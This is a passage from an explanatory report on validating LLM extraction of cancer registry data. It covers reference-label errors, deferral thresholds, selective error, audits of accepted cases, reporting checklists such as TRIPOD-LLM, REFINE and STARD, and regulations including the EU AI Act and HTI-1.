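The 96.1% may be too high. The researchers accepted all 3,884 agreed values without checking them, and if 2% of those were wrong, GPT-4o's true accuracy would be 94.3%. The physician could also consult a second copy of GPT-4o, which may have been biased towards the first copy's answers. On the other hand, the researchers automatically used the annotator's value in the 23 disagreements where scanning or anonymization seemed to have damaged the text. In the remaining disagreements, the physician sided with GPT-4o 184 times and with the annotator about 131 times.

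Routine data can be less accurate. Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, used a small open model to fill in research forms from German notes on prostate cancer patients. When a medical physicist checked the forms staff had already completed for the ten test patients, about 7.5% of the values needed correcting. The model gave a specific value that differed from the corrected forms in 8.6% of cases, an error rate close to that of the routine data. The physicist's decision was final, so the 7.5% depends on one person's judgement.

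Blank fields caused a similar problem. For 24 of the 90 patients in the development data, staff had left the date of a baseline fitness score empty, and the comparison counted any date from the model as a mismatch. The notes contained the date for 23 of the 24. Nachbar and colleagues say the model found all 23, but their table shows the right date for only 14.

Errors in the reference labels are especially misleading for deferral, because the accepted cases should contain few real errors. Suppose the software is right on 99% of accepted values but 3% of the reference labels are wrong. The measured selective error will be about 4%, so a registry that requires 97% accuracy will reject a threshold that actually achieves 99%.

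### Better reference labels

The usual remedy is double abstraction with adjudication. In the Kentucky audit, for example, two people coded each case independently and a third settled disagreements. Flatiron Health's *A framework for evaluating performance of LLM based extraction* (2025) describes the first step in the UK and Germany, where two experts abstracted the same patient records. The two abstractors' agreement rate before adjudication is worth publishing for each field. If it is low, the field may need a clearer definition before anyone can measure the software properly.

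*CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the protocol for a study of prostate MRI, treats the software's answer as a third opinion alongside those of two annotators. If the three do not all agree, the case can go to another reviewer, who assigns a value from the source documents without seeing their answers. This can expose a mistake that both annotators made. The protocol limits this review to 50 patients, which keeps the work manageable.

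Looking for disagreements will not find an error that everyone makes, so the reviewer should also check a random sample of agreed values. If a sample of 200 contains no errors, the error rate among all agreed values is probably below 1.5%.

Some developers use a model instead of human abstractors to check extracted values. *VISTA Architect* (2026) extracted 15 facts for each of 1,180 lung and chest cancer patients and had GPT-5 score all 17,700 values against the record. Clinicians checked GPT-5's scores for 30 patients. GPT-5 had also helped to produce the values, so when scoring them it could easily misread a record in the same way as the extraction system.

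Flatiron Health, a US company that supplies researchers with data from cancer patients' records, has proposed a broader check called VALID. Estevez, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*, describe its three parts:

1. Compare each field with expert human abstraction.
2. Run automated checks for implausible or contradictory values.
3. Repeat an analysis on the extracted data and see whether the result matches one from human-abstracted data or an external standard.

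VALID also breaks the results down by demographic group. The second part catches problems that field-by-field accuracy misses. Flatiron Health's *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* gives the example of a date that is wrong by a few days, which hardly matters by itself but can make events appear in the wrong order. The third part is less sensitive to errors in rare cancers, since a few dozen incorrect cases would barely change an overall survival curve.

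Flatiron has a commercial interest in the result. It says that one purpose of VALID is to assure clients that its data are fit for use. Ward, Qian and three colleagues, who applied VALID to prostate cancer in *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer Real-World Dataset*, were all Flatiron employees. The three parts are sensible, but a buyer should want someone outside the company to run them. A registry that defers cases should also run them separately on accepted and reviewed values, because good human coding of the deferred cases could hide errors in the accepted ones.

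### From the test set to live records

A registry should first use one set of checked records to settle everything that affects the output: the prompt, model version, field definitions and threshold. This usually takes many rounds. In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, cancer researchers completed only two of 14 extraction tasks without significant revision. If they had measured accuracy on the same records after every revision, the final figure would have partly reflected choosing the version that happened to suit those records.

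The registry then tests the threshold on different records. *REFINE* (Mese et al., 2026), a reporting checklist for studies of large AI models in medicine, defines testing as a final evaluation on unseen data, which researchers run once and do not use for any design choice. If the threshold fails, the registry can change it but then needs new test records.

The test records should match the ones the software will process, so they should include recent reports from every hospital and laboratory, pass through the same filters, and keep the difficult cases. The breast cancer study left out 22 of its 133 reports because the patient had more than one report or the report described more than one tumour specimen. This was reasonable for comparing GPT-4o with the annotator, but a registry would still have to code such reports, so the 96.1% doesn't apply to all its work. The number of test records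 also matters. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) tested its extraction on documents from four outside institutions, but only 14 in total.

After that, the software can run silently. It processes every new record, but staff can't see its answers and continue to code by hand. This shows the deferral rate on live records, including those that fail to load or produce unreadable output, and how much the rate varies from week to week. If the software deferred 20% of reports in the test and defers 30% now, the live records differ from the test records. The silent period also produces human codes that the software's suggestions could not have influenced. These codes still contain ordinary human errors, so before anyone calculates selective error, an adjudicator should review the cases where the software and staff disagree and a sample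 of those where they agree.

### Auditing the accepted cases

Once the software is in use, reviewers see only the deferred cases, so their corrections can't reveal errors in the cases it accepted with confidence. In the histology example, registrars correct 60 of the 200 deferred reports, but the 800 accepted reports contain another 20 errors.

Suppose a laboratory changes its template and the confident errors rise from 20 to 100, while the low-scoring reports stay the same. Registrars still review 200 reports and correct 60. Neither the deferral rate nor the correction rate changes, but selective error rises from 2.5% to 12.5%. An audit of 100 randomly chosen accepted reports would find two or three errors before the change and 12 or 13 after it.

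Checking only deferred cases also creates pressure to lower the threshold. Registrars who find that 140 of the 200 values they review were already correct may reasonably complain that the software defers too much. Without an audit of accepted cases, nobody can weigh that complaint against the number of wrong values the software accepts.

If a new fault affects 1% of accepted values, the registry needs to audit 299 of them for a 95% chance of seeing even one example. The auditors should code each report before they see the software's value, to avoid automation bias. They should also sample values from every route into the database, which the documented quality-control sample in US registries does not do.

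An audit can become more targeted as it goes on. *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* (2025) describes checking health records in waves. In the first wave, the researchers spread their checks cautiously because they knew nothing about the quality of the data, then used the results to target the second wave. They also found that the extraction software was designed as if every visit included vital signs, which is not always the case. A registry could similarly start with an even sample and then add checks for the hospitals or codes with the most errors, while keeping some purely random checks to catch unexpected faults.

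### After a change of model or data source

A new model requires repeating the whole sequence, because its accuracy and scores may both differ. Even an apparent upgrade can make results worse. When Nachbar and colleagues replaced their model with one nearly nine times as large, agreement with the reference labels on the test patients fell from 83.8% to 80%. If a better model gives lower scores, keeping the old threshold will send correct answers to reviewers unnecessarily.

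The breast cancer researchers advise using a fixed version of a commercial model so that the supplier can't change it unannounced. They also advise keeping a private set of labelled reports for testing each new version. The registry should refresh that set periodically, because if it picks the best of ten versions on the same 83 reports, the winner's score will be partly luck. A new laboratory or report template calls for the same check of accepted cases as a new hospital, even when the model stays the same.

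### What the reporting guidelines ask

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist of 19 main items and 50 subitems. Several are relevant to deferral. Researchers should explain how they set any classification threshold, how many people labelled the data and how often those people agreed, and how much autonomy the model will have. But researchers could complete the whole checklist without reporting how many cases the model declined to answer or how accurate it was on the rest.

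REFINE, which has 44 items, comes slightly closer to covering deferral. It calls for researchers to report how they selected the final output when a model produced several, including "any rejection filters", and a careful researcher could report a deferral rule there. It also calls for results by subgroup, comparisons between model versions, and arrangements for audit and oversight, but it has no item for coverage or selective error.

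STARD, the standard checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, is older and handles the problem better. Laboratory tests and scans often give unclear results, and the checklist has an item on how researchers dealt with them. *STARD 2015* suggests that the checklist may also suit other studies of how well a test performs, and an extraction system that sometimes gives no answer is a similar case.

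*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a table with three rows (positive, unclear and negative) and an "intention to diagnose" analysis, which counts every unclear result as an error. In the histology example, accuracy would be 78%, because the software gets 780 of the 1,000 reports right without help. This understates the accuracy of the whole process, since a registrar will code the 200 deferred reports, but it stops a developer from raising the reported accuracy by deferring more.

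Researchers do not always follow every item on a checklist. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 diagnostic studies in a radiology journal, and fewer than 20% explained how they handled unclear results.

### What the law requires

Gallifant and colleagues name the EU AI Act and a US rule called HTI-1 among the regulations that clinical AI may have to meet. Under Article 14 of the EU Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. The article sets no deferral rate, error limit or audit size. Deferral alone might not satisfy it, because nobody checks the accepted values unless the hospital also audits them.

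Whether Article 14 covers an extraction system depends on how the system is used. Software that counts as a medical device and needs an outside safety assessment is high-risk, so it is covered, but a tool that only codes records for cancer statistics probably is not. The 2024 US rule HTI-1 requires developers of certified health record software to disclose information about the predictive tools they supply, but it does not require a person to review any output. So in practice, hospitals and registries mostly decide how much human checking to do.

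### A minimum report

A reader needs the following facts to judge a system that defers, or to compare it with another.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Unit | Whether the system defers fields, documents or whole patient cases |
| Denominator | All records received, and how many the registry removed as irrelevant, duplicate or unreadable |
| Coverage and selective error | Both at the threshold in use, with 95% intervals, and the accuracy without deferral |
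| Fields and subgroups | The same figures for each field, hospital, cancer type and patient group, with the number of cases |
| Reference labels | Who assigned them, how often they agreed, and who settled disagreements |
| Reviewer accuracy | Accuracy on deferred cases, under normal working conditions |
| Time | Staff minutes per deferred case, plus time spent on audits and corrections |
| Threshold history | Every threshold and model version, with dates and reasons for changes |

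For the histology example, the third row would show coverage of 80% (77% to 82%), selective error of 2.5% (1.5% to 3.8%), and accuracy without deferral of 92%. These intervals assume that the reports are independent. If one report supplies several values, the analyst should calculate the interval by resampling whole reports or patients.

Dates are another example of why readers need results by field. In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer*, accuracy was above 90% for most of the 60 fields but ranged from 40% to 95% for dates. Counting dates within one month as correct raised their accuracy by up to 45 percentage points.

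Reviewer accuracy and time show how much of the final result came from people. *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning* reports accuracy, with an interval, at each stage of processing emergency records of stroke patients. Accuracy rose from 64.9% for the language model alone to 86.0% after two automated checks, and to 97.0% after clinicians reviewed the flagged items. A hospital copying the last step would also need to know what share of items the clinicians reviewed and how long the review took.

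### The report applied to two studies

The breast cancer study and the radiation oncology study both contain a rule that works like deferral, though neither was designed to test it. In the breast cancer study, a value went to a physician if GPT-4o and the annotator disagreed. In the radiation oncology study, the model could answer "Unknown", and a hospital could send those fields to a person. The table applies the minimum report to both studies, with some figures calculated from the published counts and percentages.

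| Item | Breast cancer reports: defer on disagreement | Radiation oncology notes: defer on "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One field | One field |
| Denominator | 4,232 values from 83 reports, after exclusions | 395 values from ten patients |
| Coverage | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| Selective error | Unknown, because nobody checked the agreed values | Between 9.2% and 15.2% |
| Fields and subgroups | Disagreements by field, no patient subgroups | Agreement by field, one hospital and one cancer |
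| Reference labels | One physician, for disagreements only | One person entered them and another corrected them |
| Reviewer accuracy | Not measured | Not measured |
| Time | No staff times | 16 seconds of computing per note, no staff times |
| Threshold history | One fixed rule and model version | No threshold, two model sizes tested |

The two coverage figures are similar but describe very different workloads. In the breast cancer study, an annotator had already read every report, so the rule saved the physician's time but not the annotator's. Coverage also depends on whether the rule defers single values or whole reports. Only 8.2% of values went to the physician, but that is more than four per report, so a rule that deferred whole reports would probably have deferred nearly all of them.

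The most important value missing from that column is the selective error, and it would take little work to fill in. The physician had already reviewed 348 disagreements, and checking another 200 agreed values would have given a useful upper bound on how many errors the annotator and GPT-4o shared.

In the radiation oncology study, the range for selective error comes from 22 values that the model supplied where the reference was blank or "Unknown". The lower figure assumes that all 22 were right, and the upper figure assumes that all were wrong. Deferring whenever the model answered "Unknown" would have been a poor rule. The model gave that answer for 27 values, but the reference was also "Unknown" for 19 of them, so a reviewer would have recovered only eight missing facts. At least 34 wrong values would have gone unchecked.

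The researchers already had the data for a better rule. The model generated five answers for each note, and they kept the most common value for each field. If they had also recorded how many of the five answers contained that value, they would have had a confidence score for every field and could have drawn a risk–coverage curve without running the model again.
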